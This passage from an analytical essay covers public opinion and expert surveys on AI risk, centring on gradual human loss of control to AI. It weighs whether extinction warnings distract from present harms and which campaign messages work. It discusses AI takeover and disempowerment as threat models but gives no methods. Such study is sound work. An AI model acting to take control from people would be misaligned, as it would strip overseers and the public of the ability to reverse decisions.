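The fear of losing independent thought is more closely related to human control. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Perhaps worried people avoid relying on AI, or perhaps people who rely on it come to see nothing wrong with that. If the second explanation is right, complaints will be a poor guide to where people have lost the most skill.

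Few surveys ask directly about a gradual loss of control. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports on one that did, in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 to 4 in October 2025. The "ceding of more and more control to AIs", which would leave people with less say over decisions and the future, came seventh. Misinformation came first, concentration of power fifth, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain, thirteenth.

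The sample was small, and many of the middle scores were too close to rank with confidence. But every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above "somewhat concerned". People evidently worry about a gradual loss of control when they hear it described plainly, and apparently no less than they worry about superintelligence.

In a Quinnipiac poll, about 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents doing harm, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. This suggests that more of the public shares Davidson's main worry than Carlsmith's. A gradual handover fits neither answer, because it can happen without any human or AI intending harm.

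Preventing it still has broad support. In an October 2026 poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation. However, people can call a goal very important in a survey without giving anything up. A harder question would be how much growth or convenience they would sacrifice for it.

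### The charge that extinction talk distracts

In 2023 Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking the risk seriously. The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American for focusing on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". They also warned that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords took a similar view of what policymakers should focus on, but accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

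The charge includes the testable claim that people who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

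Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

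The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

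An asterisk marks the results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made people take existential harm more seriously. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, partly meant to check such results, did not reproduce the fall. Judging by its published figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Its participants also rated present harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

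This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, since reading about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from present harms, at least not immediately. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens others. The first experiment gives this some support, because extinction headlines also made AI seem more capable of present harms, but the third did not clearly repeat that result. In Travis M.'s study, people who were more worried about any one of the 16 concerns also tended to be more worried about each of the others, though that could simply mean some people dislike AI in general.

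The experiments didn't measure the effects of years of coverage. Participants read five headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, while a newspaper reader might see hundreds of articles about extinction and very few about faulty benefits software. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" draw attention away from present ones, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

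### Money and lawmaking

People can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a research funder with a fixed budget can spend more on one subject only by spending less on another. If a funder with \$10 million moves \$4 million from work on biased hiring software to work on AI takeover, the hiring research loses that money, however many people still worry about biased hiring. Extinction warnings might also persuade the funder to double its AI budget, in which case both subjects could gain. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study funders, so their results don't show which outcome is more common. A direct test would follow grants for both subjects over several years and check whether one fell as the other rose, while allowing for growth in the total.

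Legislators' time is limited too. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed mostly at severe accidents with the most capable models. Whether this distracted them from other harms depends on what they would otherwise have done. They might have passed stronger laws on deepfakes or automated benefits decisions, or nothing on AI at all. The incident reports required by the laws they did pass could also help expose smaller harms.

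Voters' low concern about AI may be a bigger obstacle than competition among AI risks. In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in that year's midterm elections, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters have little electoral reason to spend time on AI harms of any kind. The three state laws show that politicians sometimes act anyway, but when voters pay little attention, companies and other organised interests have more influence over the content of a law.

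### What experts think will happen

Experts seem to find a loss of everyday control much more likely than extinction. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would make smart machines that let people easily control most decisions involving technology, and 56% said no. The sample wasn't representative, because it included only experts who chose to reply. The question was also about easy control, so a system with its off switch five menus deep would fail the test even though its users would still have some control.

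Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask about more extreme outcomes. In late 2023, Katja Grace and five colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes, and the median answer was 10%.

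The higher answer is strange because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it shouldn't be more likely than all the ways together. The extra words in the question probably made one kind of disaster easier to imagine. Differences of a few percentage points in such surveys therefore mean little. The answers also predate most of the progress and all of the incidents of 2026.

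The question also joins two outcomes that call for different responses. Write $X$ for extinction and $D$ for permanent and severe disempowerment in which people survive. Since both can't be the final outcome,

$$P(X \text{ or } D) = P(X) + P(D).$$

Three imaginary researchers could all answer 5% and disagree about almost everything else:

| Researcher | Extinction | Severe, permanent disempowerment | Comfortable life with little influence | Answer to the survey |
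|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Carla | 0.5% | 4.5% | 60% | 5% |

Ana would probably want governments to focus on containing dangerous systems. Ben would worry more about being able to take decisions back. Carla expects most people to lose their influence but live prosperously, which she doesn't consider "severe" disempowerment, so the survey would miss the outcome she thinks most likely.

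A headline reporting their answer as "5% chance of extinction" would be roughly right for Ana and wrong by a factor of ten for the other two. Separate questions would fix this by letting researchers give one probability for extinction, another for survival with no realistic way to regain influence, and a third for a large loss of influence that people could still reverse.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs and children?

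Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people who want stronger rules on AI should mostly stop campaigning on extinction. Their reasons are psychological: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

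Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and several international summits, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about such cases will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader measures, including some against catastrophe.

Their own focus groups suggest a problem with the most popular theme, jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can be more popular than others without getting anyone to call their representative. The test also took place before the Hugging Face attack. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to people having seen real cities destroyed.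 If they are right, the incidents of 2026 may have made warnings about AI takeover easier to believe.

Better explanations alone may not raise concern much. In Travis M.'s study, half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by only 0.14 points on the scale from 0 to 4, which could have been chance. Who gives the warning may matter as well. Politico found that about half of Americans think AI leaders believe their own warnings about extinction, while 26% think the warnings are marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders.

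A more serious objection is that a campaign on concrete harms might succeed without addressing the largest risk. If it won a law that made chatbots safe for children, parents would be relieved and politicians would move on, but the law wouldn't affect whether a board could still run its company without AI. Campaigners would then have to start again on an issue with no victims they could show the public.

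The objection is weaker for jobs, because protecting jobs also protects some of the influence people have from being needed. But a campaign against job loss could win either a monthly payment or rules that keep employers relying on people, and only the rules would do much to keep control from shifting to AI.

Campaigners may not have to choose between describing the danger accurately and getting attention. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test a message about keeping people in charge, and in the October poll human control was about as popular a goal as protecting workers. Campaigners could test a concrete version of that message, such as "a person must be able to overturn any decision about your benefits", against their best messages about jobs and children.

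### What the press covers

There seems to be no good count of how often the press covers a gradual loss of control. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles about AI from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets, published between January and June 2026. Its special topics included military uses, a backlash among Generation Z and the role of chief executives. These topics show that a large study of AI coverage can be organised around other subjects, but not that the press neglected gradual loss of control.

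Researchers also leave out a slow handover to AI. Hoes and Gilardi compared existential risks with immediate ones, and a slow handover doesn't fit well in either group. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between harmful people and harmful agents. If surveys rarely mention a slow handover, low concern about it could partly reflect the questions.

Counting articles that use the phrase "gradual disempowerment" would probably underestimate coverage of it. Newspapers report on Medicare's use of AI, graduates who can't find office jobs, and AI systems with seats in boardrooms or cabinets. Each may be part of the process, but a reader could follow all of these stories without seeing the argument that connects them. A better study would record whether each article covers who can still reverse the decisions it describes.

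Gradual loss of control also lacks the kind of event that usually changes public opinion. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worries that it will take a crisis for AI to become a bigger issue. But if a ministry lost its last employee who could do the work without AI, its website would probably keep running and nobody would have a reason to alert the press.
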